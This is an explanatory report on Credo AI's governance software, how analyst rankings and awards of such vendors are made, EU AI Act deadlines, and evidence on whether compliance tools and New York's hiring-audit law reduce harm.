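# Credo AI and AI governance software: recognition and criticism

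## What Credo AI sells, and to whom

Credo AI is a Californian company that sells AI governance software, which lists an organisation's AI systems, assigns rules to each one, and stores evidence that people followed the rules. Its customers are usually deployers, which are organisations that use an AI model or a product built on one, rather than the developers that trained the model. For example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring model is a deployer. Business magazines and market analysts have repeatedly given Credo AI awards. Critics of the industry doubt that compliance software does much to reduce harm, or that it addresses the risks of the most capable models at all.

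Credo AI's chief executive, Navrina Singh, told a US House subcommittee that the company was founded in March 2020 (*Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, 2022). AIwire (2021) also names a co-founder, Eli Chen, an engineer who came from Netflix and Twitter. Singh had spent about twenty years working on products at Microsoft and Qualcomm and sat on the board of the Mozilla Foundation. The OECD's profile, *Navrina Singh*, also lists her as a member of the committee that advises the US president on AI.

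By October 2021 Credo AI had raised $5.5 million. In July 2024 it announced a $21 million round at a valuation of $101 million, about double its 2022 valuation, bringing the total raised to $41.3 million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Tech governance startup Credo AI gets 101 million valuation* (2024). Two investors had other ties to the company. Mozilla Ventures belongs to the Mozilla group, and Credo AI's own account of the round, *Accelerating Global Growth and Innovation in AI Governance*, also lists Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, as a customer.

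That account also names Mastercard and the defence firm Northrop Grumman. A later sales page, *Evaluating AI Governance Vendors?*, which cites a 2026 award, names Mastercard, Autodesk and McKinsey. It also offers advisory services, in which Credo AI's staff run workshops and set up the software. The main product page, *Measurable Trust for Every AI System*, claims more than 30 partners, including Microsoft, IBM and Databricks. In May 2025 Credo AI launched an integration with Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for building AI applications. Governance staff can use it to specify which evaluations they need, and developers can run them in their usual tools.

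### A loan model on its way through the platform

Suppose a bank in the EU wants to buy a model that scores loan applicants. The steps in this example come from Credo AI's *Reviews Documentation* and its user glossary.

The head of consumer lending first registers a "use case", the platform's basic unit, which is a product or project in a particular setting and may contain several models. She enters the domain (credit risk prediction), the region, the industry, the type of AI and a short description. An administrator adds the supplier to a separate list of vendors. According to Credo AI's *Vendor Registry (BETA)*, the supplier's status is "Open" until an administrator reviews it and changes the status to "OK" or "Rejected". All of this information comes from the bank's own staff, though software may have written some of it. *Announcing General Availability of Govern AI Assistant (GAIA)* (Aldana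 and Stewart, 2026) introduced an AI assistant that reads a project plan and drafts the description, the questionnaire answers, the likely risks and the matching controls. A person then edits, accepts or rejects each draft.

The next step is an intake questionnaire about where, how and why the bank will use the model. The bank's governance team writes the questions and attaches triggers to the answers. A "yes" to a question about judging individuals' creditworthiness might move the use case into the high-risk category, add the legal department as a reviewer, and apply a "policy pack", which is a set of controls for one law or standard. A control is a measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a required test, an approval or a limit on access.

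Three packs would probably apply to this bank. They cover the EU AI Act, which is binding law; the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency; and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, against which outside auditors can certify it. The bank's own answers determine which of Credo AI's packs apply, so one wrong answer can drop a whole law from the list.

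The platform also recommends risk scenarios, such as that the model may be biased against underrepresented groups. Each scenario has an inherent risk level, before any controls, and a residual level, after them. If the bank records that a loan officer will look at every refusal, the residual level can fall before anyone has run the model on an applicant.

The scenarios and packs together form a governance plan. Reviewers vote to sign off, request changes or object, and a governance administrator then decides. Credo AI says the most common outcome is "Approve with Plan", which lets the project proceed on the agreed terms. An administrator can give this approval while requested changes are still open, so much of the evidence can arrive afterward.

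In this case the evidence has to come from the supplier, because the bank did not build the model. Shattuck (2023) wrote in *Vendor Risk Assessment Portal*, when the portal launched, that the supplier receives an email with a login and must prove that its product meets the policy pack's requirements. Unless the bank insists on an outside test, it is relying on self-attestation, the supplier's own statement that it complies. Still, in one of Shattuck's cases, a large company checked a recruitment vendor against New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and found possible compliance problems before enforcement began.

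One entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes a reinsurer that used Credo AI's software to run standard bias and performance assessments without writing code by hand. Bias tests are harder to supply than policy documents, because doing them well requires data on people's protected characteristics. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes this easier for companies that deploy AI systems, such as banks, by letting them process sensitive personal data, exceptionally and under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. Providers of high-risk systems already had this permission.

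Once the model is in use, monitoring depends on a data feed from the bank or the supplier. Credo AI advertises drift detection, which spots changes in a model's behaviour over time, and continuous evaluation of AI agents' traces. An AI agent is a system that takes actions with software tools, often over many steps, and a trace is the record of those steps. A loan-scoring model produces scores rather than traces, so the bank would rely on drift statistics or whatever the supplier chose to report.

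At the end, the platform generates a risk report, a compliance report and a log of every action, and someone at the bank attests that the requirements are complete. A regulator who opens the file can see who was responsible for each control and which document they attached. Whoever at the bank read the supplier's bias test has to judge whether it was any good.

### Ten platforms side by side

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026), a paper for the human-computer interaction conference CHI, compares ten commercial platforms by the features their vendors explicitly support. It lists Credo AI, LumeNova, VerifyWise and Collibra among the products that assess compliance by questionnaire, with a separate form for each regulation. OneTrust, OpenLayer and Vanta instead scan code or system data, which works only after the system has been built.

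| Platform | Model testing listed | Compliance assessment listed | Published price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credo AI | No | Yes | None |
| IBM watsonx.governance | Yes | No | $36,000 a year |
| Collibra AI Governance | Yes | Yes | $170,000 a year |
| Atlan | Yes | No | From $100,000 a year |
| OneTrust | Yes | Yes | $827 to $2,275 a month |
| VerifyWise | Yes | Yes | $799 a month |
| Vanta | No | Yes | From $14,000 a year |
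| LumeNova | Yes | Yes | None |
| OpenLayer | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Yes | No | $29,462 a month |

IBM's price covers five use cases and 25 users. Amazon's price is for running one unit of a Claude model around the clock, so it is a poor guide to what governance costs. Credo AI sells both directly and through Microsoft's marketplace listing, *Credo AI*, and buyers have to ask for a quote either way.

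The "No" under model testing is a little harsh. An earlier Credo AI product page offered a fairness toolkit and a Python library for adding governance checks to a company's software pipeline, and the current one lists automated red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Yang and colleagues were also presenting their own tool, PASTA, which uses a language model to compare a system's documentation with five policies in under two minutes and for about $3, so it also relies on descriptions of the system. But their main point about Credo AI is consistent with the company's own manuals, which show that the compliance assessment relies on answers and uploaded evidence. Customers may include a test of the model as part of that evidence.

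### Finished features and previews

Credo AI's main product page presents discovery, registration, risk assessment, compliance and runtime control as modules of one platform, but they are at very different stages of development. The registry, policy packs and review process are established products, and the GAIA assistant has been generally available since May 2026. The page also promises compliance ten times faster, but the only support it offers is a customer's testimonial.

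The agent registry is a newer product, which Credo AI launched as a public preview in September 2025 (Aldana, 2025, *The Era of AI Agents Has Arrived*). It is an inventory of a company's agents that records each one's capabilities, access permissions and degree of autonomy. The current product page does not label it a preview.

Shadow AI discovery is meant to find the AI tools that employees use without approval. Kadapatti (2025), in *Shadow AI Discovery*, described a product that connects to a company's existing security systems and catalogues which tools people in each department use. In June 2026, Credo AI's sign-up page, *Join the Shadow AI Discovery Private Preview Program*, still offered only a private preview and listed two conflicting dates for full release, the last quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Without discovery, the bank's registry holds only the systems that someone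 chose to register.

Control of agents while they run is the least finished part of what Credo AI sells. Aldana (2026) announced a research preview of Agent Governor on 14 July 2026 in *Introducing Credo AI Agent Governor*. The product installs rules in the harness, the software that runs an agent and determines which tools and data it can reach. At each step, the rules allow the action, block it, escalate it to a person, or advise the agent. In Aldana's example, a coding agent may read the company's code but not its stored passwords, and the harness blocks a destructive command. Unlike a questionnaire, a rule in the harness applies regardless of what anyone wrote on a form. So far, Agent Governor works only with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Credo AI's *Agent Governor* page offers no guarantee of service for production use. In late September 2026, Credo AI still labelled it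 a research preview. The product page lists links to other enforcement points, such as the gateways through which programs call a model, as "planned".

### Governance and security

In *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*, Credo AI sharply distinguishes AI governance, its own business, from AI security. It describes governance as showing boards, regulators and auditors whether an organisation's AI is responsible, compliant and accountable. Security is the work of engineers who protect the AI from attack and misuse, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. It would be a security failure if a fraudster found a way to make a bank's lending model approve bad loans, but a governance failure if the model worked exactly as designed and turned down creditworthy people because of where they live.

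The distinction is sound for a loan model but weaker for agents. Agent Governor keeps coding agents away from stored passwords, which is ordinary security work. The wider market doesn't keep the two apart either. *AI Governance Platforms*, by the research firm Gartner, lists automated enforcement at runtime as a mandatory feature of the category and includes security and data leakage among the risks these platforms should cover.

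### The market, and the laws behind it

In June 2026, Gartner counted more than 100 vendors that market AI governance capabilities, a figure Credo AI quotes. Gartner's *Critical Capabilities for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) assessed 13 of them, including specialists such as Credo AI, Holistic AI, Monitaur and Saidot and large software companies such as IBM, SAP and ServiceNow. The large companies can add governance to products their customers already own, or give it away. In April, Credo AI's partner Microsoft released a free open-source toolkit that enforces policies on agents as they run (Microsoft, 2026).

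Buyers may confuse Credo AI's work with that of certifiers or frontier-model evaluators. Certifiers audit a company against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the newer AIUC-1 for agents, and issue a certificate. Frontier-model evaluators, such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, test the most capable general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. Credo AI's platform can hold the results of either, but the company's customer is the organisation whose compliance is in question.

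Some of the demand comes from a backlog in governing AI. In Credo AI's own survey of 371 senior leaders, 60% had AI in use across several departments and 4% governed it at scale; one director had received more than 100 requests to use AI and approved six. Most of the rest comes from legal requirements. Yang and colleagues found Credo AI packs for New York's hiring law and for Colorado's SB 21-169, which concerns discrimination by insurers, but the EU AI Act is the largest source of obligations.

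The Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). A bank that uses AI to check creditworthiness must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, as VDE, a German engineering association, points out. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, adds that people can demand an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them.

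These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Microsoft cited when it launched its toolkit, but an amending law, the omnibus, delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also softened the duty to train staff, so companies must now take measures to support AI literacy rather than ensure it.

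Other deadlines still fall in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives providers until 2 December 2026 to put transparency measures for AI-generated content in place, and gives December 2026 as the date for a new ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent. Neither rule has much to do with lending. Credit assessment is among the deferred uses, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so the bank with the loan model has until December 2027.

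## What Credo AI's awards and rankings measure

Credo AI's press releases list its awards and rankings together, but the organisations behind them select companies in two different ways. Companies apply to become one of the World Economic Forum's Technology Pioneers or to join Fast Company's list of innovative companies, and the organisers choose among the applicants. Forrester and Gartner, research firms that advise businesses on buying technology, themselves choose which vendors to compare and then grade them.

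### Technology Pioneers and innovative companies

On 10 May 2022 the World Economic Forum (2022), the Swiss foundation that runs the annual Davos meeting, named Credo AI one of that year's 100 Technology Pioneers. The companies came from 30 countries and ranged from a builder of vertical farms to Colossal Biosciences, which wants to bring back extinct species. The Forum's entire description of Credo AI was "Operationalizing responsible artificial intelligence".

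The World Economic Forum's *Technology Pioneers Community*, a guide for the following year's applicants, lists some criteria that are simple thresholds: companies should be independent, privately held, less than ten years old and worth less than $1 billion, and should generally have raised a first or second large round of venture capital. Credo AI was two years old and worth about $50 million, well within the limits on age and value. Other criteria require judgement, such as whether the company is truly innovative, whether its leaders can give time to the Forum's work, and whether it has the potential for a substantial long-term impact on business and society. Applicants supply business information in confidence, so outsiders cannot check what the Forum relied on. The Forum charges no fee to apply or join.

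Membership lasts two years and brings publicity, contact with officials and executives, and invitations to the Forum's meetings, though not automatically to Davos. Under the World Economic Forum's *Selection Criteria* for the 2027 cohort, chief executives are expected to commit about five hours a quarter and attend at least one global event a year. Mishler (2022), in *Credo AI Named as Technology Pioneer 2022 by World Economic Forum*, wrote on the company's blog that the recognition "solidifies our status as a catalyst for change on the world stage", although under its own criteria the Forum selects young companies for their potential.

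Singh's OECD profile lists her as a Young Global Leader, part of a Forum programme for rising leaders, and as a former member of the Forum's council on the future of AI. Neither role is a selection criterion, and there is no evidence that either affected the choice.

The 2022 cohort also included AllHere, which sold AI chatbots to schools. In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* that it had charged AllHere's founder with fraud, accusing her of lying about the company's revenue. In April 2025 she was in talks to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Griffin*. The charges are unrelated to Credo AI and are relevant here only because readers may mistake the designation for a check on a company's claims. The Forum does not offer it as one.

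Fast Company, an American business magazine, ranked Credo AI sixth in applied AI on its 2026 list, according to Credo AI's *Guides, Playbooks & Reports*. The magazine's editors and writers reviewed thousands of submissions and honoured 720 companies across 59 sectors and regions, about a dozen in each, alongside a main list of 50. The editor-in-chief said the chosen companies pair bold ideas with "measurable impact". In its press release about the list, Credo AI names large customers to illustrate its own impact.

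### Ten vendors in the Forrester Wave

A Forrester Wave compares the vendors in one technology market for prospective buyers. The Wave for AI governance solutions, from the third quarter of 2025, graded ten vendors. To qualify, a vendor had to sell a product that supported a whole governance programme, come up often in Forrester's conversations with its enterprise clients, and be regarded as a competitor by other vendors, according to Spotlight's *How does Forrester define the AI Governance Solutions market in 2025?*, a third-party summary. These criteria would have excluded a good product that few large companies had heard of.

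Forrester's process takes about 18 weeks. Vendors answer a questionnaire, demonstrate the product, and name customers for Forrester to interview or survey. The analyst can also speak to other customers. The analyst then scores each vendor on a written scale, weights the criteria by importance, and shows vendors their initial scores so they can respond before publication. Vendors cannot opt out. If one declines to take part, Forrester may still score it from public information, interviews and estimates.

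Spotlight's *Top Vendor Products for AI Governance Solutions in 2025* lists Credo AI and IBM as the only two Leaders, the highest of three tiers in Forrester's evaluation. Credo AI scored five out of five in 12 criteria. Collibra, which was rated a Strong Performer, one tier lower, says there were more than 19 criteria in total. Four of Credo AI's top marks were for strategy: vision, innovation, adoption and partner ecosystem. The other eight were for the product, including its catalogue of AI systems, its user interface and its "AI regulatory compliance audit". Forrester gave that last mark for the software's auditing features and did not audit any customer's compliance.

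Forrester also gave Credo AI full marks for "AI quality and testing workflows", although Yang and colleagues found no model testing among the features the platform explicitly supports. Both findings can be right if Forrester was grading how the platform assigns tests and collects the results, as the word "workflows" suggests.

Customer feedback appears separately, as a marker on the chart. Monitaur, a smaller specialist, was a Strong Performer overall and also a "Customer Favorite", a label for vendors with especially good feedback. Credo AI does not claim that label in its announcement.

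### Gartner's thirteen

Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, dated 16 June 2026, placed Credo AI among the Visionaries, below the Leaders. A Magic Quadrant is a chart that plots vendors by "ability to execute" on the vertical axis and "completeness of vision" on the horizontal axis.

Gartner's *FAQ* lists 15 weighted criteria behind the two axes. Seven concern execution: the product, the company's overall viability, sales and pricing, responsiveness to the market, marketing, customer experience, and operations. The eight for vision include understanding of the market, innovation, the business model, and the vendor's plans for its product and for particular industries and regions. The current product is therefore one of 15 criteria. ITSM.tools' *Most Software Buyers Misuse the Gartner Magic Quadrant* makes the same point to buyers who read the chart as a ranking of software.

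| Quadrant | Ability to execute | Completeness of vision | Vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaders | Higher | Higher | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
| Challengers | Higher | Lower | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Lower | Higher | Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp, Monitaur, OneTrust |
| Niche Players | Lower | Lower | Cranium AI, Relyance AI, Saidot, SAP |

These placements come from OneTrust's description of the chart, and OneTrust is itself one of the Visionaries. It puts Credo AI and Monitaur below the other three vendors in that quadrant, which means Gartner rated their ability to execute lower. Gartner defines Visionaries as vendors that share its view of where the market is going but whose ability to deliver is "less proven", and says this is typical in a growing market. On another page, Gartner says Visionaries "do not yet execute well".

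Credo AI presents the report as a sign that AI governance has become a mature market. Gartner is more cautious. It publishes Magic Quadrants for markets that are established and viable, and in a passage of its companion report that Holistic AI quotes, it calls the AI governance market "nascent" and finds that few products meet the full needs of large organisations.

### One company, two verdicts

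Timing may explain part of the difference between Forrester's verdict and Gartner's. Forrester stopped counting new features on 14 May 2025, while Gartner's chart shows the market as of May 2026, so competitors had a year to improve. Both rankings predate Agent Governor.

Forrester and Gartner also reward different things. According to Spotlight's summary, Forrester treats having started out in governance as the strongest predictor of how complete a vendor's product will be. That favours specialists, and Forrester analyst Michele Goetz wrote that "Credo AI focuses on AI governance, full stop." Gartner's execution axis includes financial viability, sales and operations, where a start-up may look weak beside IBM. Size cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Gartner placed SAP among the Niche Players. Forrester's evidence also makes a shortage of large customers an unlikely reason,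 since Goetz wrote that Credo AI had the highest adoption rate among large global enterprises.

Gartner graded the products themselves in a companion report, *Critical Capabilities*, dated a day later. It scored the same 13 vendors on 13 capabilities, such as keeping a registry, collecting evidence, routing approvals, tracking the business value of AI, and being easy to install. It then compared them for four uses: risk and compliance, security, governance operations, and the governance of agents.

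Holistic AI, the only Challenger, had the highest score for risk and compliance, 3.90 out of 5. Credo AI therefore cannot have scored above 3.90 for this use case, the closest to its main business. Gartner's public abstract gives no scores for any vendor, and Credo AI's page about the Magic Quadrant does not mention its own. For agent governance, ModelOp (2026) reports that it tied with IBM for the top score, 3.97. ModelOp is a Visionary and IBM a Leader, so a vendor can match the best product score for a use case and still rank lower on execution.

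Gartner had already named Credo AI a "Cool Vendor" in AI cybersecurity governance in 2025, which Jana (2025) celebrated on the company's blog. The category is odd because the company insists that governance and security are separate disciplines.

### How Forrester and Gartner earn money from vendors

Gartner says that a vendor cannot buy a place in a Magic Quadrant and that being a client does not affect whether or where it appears. But Gartner's *Ombuds FAQs* list other things vendors pay it for, including research services, conference exhibition space, and the right to share its reports. Gartner also sells vendors strategic advice. Gartner (2025) forbids analysts to use advice sessions to discuss research in progress or to suggest how a vendor could improve its position, and analysts may not own shares in the companies they cover. At Forrester, an analyst who is evaluating a vendor declines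 its requests for advice on that market until the Wave is published, which implies that vendors can buy such advice at other times.

In *Do you need to pay Gartner to be in the Magic Quadrant*, Rossiter (2016) wrote that in his experience the vast majority of analysts are independent, whether or not vendors are their clients. His job is to manage vendors' dealings with analysts, so he has seen the process from the vendors' side, but he also has a professional interest in people trusting the results.

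Forrester also charges vendors after publication for a licence to use the Wave chart or a "Leader" badge in their marketing, and Gartner sells similar rights. Credo AI offers visitors to its website free access to the Magic Quadrant, which suggests that it bought a licence. In *Gartner Magic Quadrant for AI Governance Platforms 2026*, IBM asks readers for their contact details in exchange for the report, so the ranking also helps it find sales leads. Truyo offers the report too. At least six of the 13 vendors have advertised their placement, and none of those six was a Niche Player.

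Forrester forbids vendors from describing a Wave result as an award, a validation or an endorsement. In Credo AI's press release, Singh said, "We believe this recognition validates our belief" that trustworthy AI depends on making governance operational. Forrester allows vendors to state opinions that are labeled as such, so "we believe" may have kept the sentence within the rules, though a hurried reader could easily miss the distinction.

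None of this is evidence that Credo AI paid for its positions. The more realistic concern is that Forrester and Gartner can sell more licences when more vendors have results worth advertising. Apart from Rossiter's testimony, the assurances of independence come from the two firms.

### Choosing among 100 vendors

The best argument for analyst rankings is that most buyers could not do the research themselves. A bank that wants a governance platform can ask for a few demonstrations, but Forrester's analyst saw ten vendors answer the same questions and spoke to their customers. Gartner narrowed a field of more than 100 vendors to 13. It draws on more than 23,000 vendor briefings across all its markets and on its clients' accounts of the products they use.

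Buyers also have good reason to consider more than the software. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts spending of $492 million in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. Shared evenly among 100 vendors, the 2026 total would be less than $5 million each, so some will probably fail or sell themselves to a competitor. A bank that keeps its compliance records on a platform needs the supplier to survive, and Gartner's viability criterion addresses that risk. Gartner calls the Magic Quadrant a starting point and tells buyers not to rely on it alone.

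### Harm is not among the criteria

The Forum looks for potential and Fast Company for innovation. Forrester and Gartner grade the vendor, its software and its customers' experience of both. None of the four published methods measures how much harm a product has prevented or tests a customer's AI systems. Gartner attaches a notice to its reports stating that they consist of opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact".

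Suppose the bank with the loan model had been one of Credo AI's reference customers. Forrester could have asked its compliance staff whether the platform saved time and whether they would buy it again. Finding out whether the platform reduced harm would have meant comparing how many creditworthy applicants the bank wrongly refused before and after installing it. Forrester's method does not require that comparison or interviews with the applicants.

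Vendors nominate the reference customers, and Forrester's published factors for rating their feedback cover satisfaction, response rates, customer size and how much of the product the customer has used. A reference customer could still tell an analyst about a biased model that the platform helped to catch, which would be real evidence.

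## Does compliance software reduce harm or mainly produce paperwork?

None of the award-givers or analysts measured harm, so the belief that governance platforms prevent it rests mostly on arguments about how the software works. Defenders first point to the platforms' inventories of AI systems, because a bank cannot test a loan model for bias, or withdraw it, if the people responsible do not know that a branch is using it.

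The same problem arises with New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring software. The law covers a tool only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), therefore advises employers to list all their hiring and promotion software and record how much weight each tool's output carries. The firm sells help with this, but the advice is sound, because an employer that does not know what software it uses cannot tell whether the law applies.

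How complete an AI inventory is depends on what people report. New York City relies on its own agencies to report the AI they use, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office said its latest annual list documented a record number of tools, which could mean better reporting or just more tools.

Defenders also argue that the software makes it easier to establish responsibility, because it records named owners and approvals. If a bank promised that a loan officer would look at every refusal and nobody did, the log shows who made the promise and who accepted it. Without a log, each department can say it thought another was responsible.

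The third argument is that shared records make outside audits easier, and there is good evidence of the difficulties without them. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find under Local Law 144. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on this because employers posted the audits in different places and formats and sometimes overwrote old ones. In 86% of the audits they could not find when the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they could not identify the job. They recommend a central repository, machine-readable files and version numbers for each tool. A governance platform could easily supply the last two.

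According to all three arguments, software makes problems easier to find, which helps only if someone looks for them and then acts. One Credo AI customer did check its recruitment vendor for problems, but Credo AI reported the case itself and did not estimate how many applicants the problems affected.

### How paperwork and harm can come apart

Critics reply that a company can meet every visible requirement without anyone lying and still leave much of the harm in place. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models this as a game between a vendor that sells an AI system and a deployer that buys it, such as the loan model's supplier and the bank. A regulator applies fixed penalties. The paper does not name Credo AI or include governance platforms as players.

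The vendor first chooses how auditable to make its product and how much to spend on mitigation, meaning work that lowers the chance of harm. The bank buys only if auditability reaches a minimum set by procurement rules or certification, and then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the vendor only if evidence surfaces, which is more likely when the product is auditable and the bank monitors it.

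Making the model more auditable than the minimum costs the vendor money and makes a penalty more likely, so the vendor stops at the minimum. The bank monitors only as far as the evidence would help it, for example by supporting a claim for compensation or a credible threat to leave. If the bank has built its lending process around this one model, leaving is expensive and the threat is weak, so the bank monitors less. The vendor then faces less risk of a penalty and spends less on mitigation. Burnat and Davidson call it proxy compliance when the vendor meets the visible minimum but mitigates less than would be best for society.

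The vendor's choice of mitigation, e*, follows this equation:

e* = (λF / k_e) × (H + Δ)

Here λF is the scale of the penalty and k_e is the cost of mitigation. Δ is the vendor's exposure to independent audits that it does not control. H is its exposure through ordinary channels:

H = 1 − exp(−αt̄ − βm*) / (1 + βm*)

In this formula, t̄ is the minimum auditability, m* is the bank's monitoring, and α and β describe how strongly each produces evidence. H is slightly larger than the chance of detection because the bank monitors a safer product less closely. This gives the vendor an extra reason to mitigate.

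In the paper's worked example, the chance of harm without mitigation is 60%, the minimum auditability is 0.2, and the cost and sensitivity values are all 1. The switching cost, s, is 9 for a locked-in bank and 1 for a bank that can leave more easily. The table gives the paper's three results and three that are not in the paper, which come from solving its equations with one value changed.

| Setting | Expected harm | Source of the figure |
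| --- | --- | --- |
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 0.372 | Burnat and Davidson |
| High lock-in, monitoring at half the cost | 0.338 | Additional calculation |
| High lock-in, minimum auditability doubled to 0.4 | 0.249 | Additional calculation |
| Easier switching, no independent audit | 0.272 | Burnat and Davidson |
| Easier switching, monitoring at half the cost | 0.213 | Additional calculation |
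| Easier switching, strong independent audit | 0 | Burnat and Davidson |

The zero in the last row comes from the audit. The example sets audit exposure at 1, and with these values about 0.42 is enough to remove all the harm, whether or not the bank can leave.

Burnat and Davidson describe the numbers as illustrative, so they are not estimates for real banks. The model also has only one vendor and one round. A vendor that hopes to sell to other banks may mitigate more than the model predicts to protect its reputation. But the model also assumes that the bank can see, before it buys, how much mitigation the vendor has done, which is generous to the bank.

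### Cheaper monitoring and cheaper documents

In the additional calculations, a governance platform that halved the bank's monitoring cost, k_m, from 1 to 0.5 would reduce expected harm by about 9% if the bank is locked in and by about 22% if it can leave more easily. Monitoring cost and switching cost, s, affect the result only through the product k_m(1 + s). A locked-in bank would therefore have to cut its monitoring cost by 80% to gain as much as it would from easier switching.

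The mitigation equation omits the vendor's cost of becoming auditable, which includes the cost of preparing documents. Software that only makes a vendor's paperwork cheaper therefore does not reduce expected harm. This is the critics' best argument against questionnaires and evidence portals.

Defenders reasonably answer that cheaper documentation lets buyers and regulators demand more of it. In the model, doubling the minimum auditability cuts harm to 0.249 even for a locked-in bank, a bigger improvement than easier switching. But auditability here means things like a contractual right to test the system, complete disclosure and permission to publish the results, so a longer policy document would not count.

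Credo AI's policy packs and supplier portal mainly organise documents, while its drift detection and Agent Governor could help reduce harm by making monitoring cheaper. The registry might also make it a little easier to switch suppliers, since a bank that has written down its requirements can put a rival supplier through the same checks.

EU law leaves much of the evidence with the vendor. Burnat and Davidson point out that Article 43 and Annex VI of the AI Act allow an internal-control route for some classes of high-risk system, in which the provider assesses its own system and declares that it conforms, without a required outside check. Credit scoring systems can follow this route. In the model, documents that the provider controls mainly raise auditability, and only independent testing raises Δ.

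The EU AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, under Article 73. In the model, these reports add to the vendor's exposure even when the bank is not monitoring the vendor, as long as the reports are complete and a regulator follows them up. Liability for the harm itself would also work, regardless of how auditable the vendor had made its product. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025, which would only have made fault easier to prove. The EU's revised product liability law covers software and does not require proof of fault, but an injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link.

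### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 is a useful test because it requires an independent audit, the strongest remedy in the model. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use a covered tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about that audit is public, and candidates or employees have been notified. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

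Local Law 144 audits report impact ratios. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign of possible discrimination. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though people suing the employer could use that result as evidence.

Few employers posted audit reports or notices. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice.

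The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that their tools fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was required to have one. For the same reason, they say, nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. The law did change the behaviour of at least one company, which said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in the city.

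The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, if not most, tools on the market would score below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for audits of covered tools and then declined to post the audits. This is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable results, although Wright and colleagues say they cannot prove this from their data.

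Gerchick and colleagues examined a larger sample, 116 audits published by November 2024, and found less favorable results, with 53% containing at least one ratio below 0.8. They also found audits that could not have revealed much about bias. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. If those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 once their unknown results were counted. A few audits used test data, and in some of those the auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random. Others pooled data from several employers, so a reader could not tell how the tool treated applicants to the company that posted the audit.

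Some of the auditors belong to the industry this law helped create. Holistic AI, the Challenger in Gartner's chart, produced a fifth of the audit reports. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software their company built to automate compliance with the law and raise problems with its metrics, its demographic categories and the reliability of the data. Automating the required calculation lowers its cost but doesn't fix those problems.

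The New York State Comptroller concluded in a December 2025 audit that the city department's enforcement was ineffective. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

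That comparison supports the critics, because a regulator had the documents and missed most of what was wrong with them. It also supports the defenders, because the Comptroller could catch the regulator's mistakes only by rereading documents that companies had to publish. In the model's terms, the law created an audit but very little exposure. The employer decides whether the law covers it and hires the auditor, who often cannot see the vendor's data, and a bad result has no automatic consequence.

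Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Their firm, DCI, sells these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. The department agreed to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of the tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to create a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which is weak reassurance given how few complaints it received.

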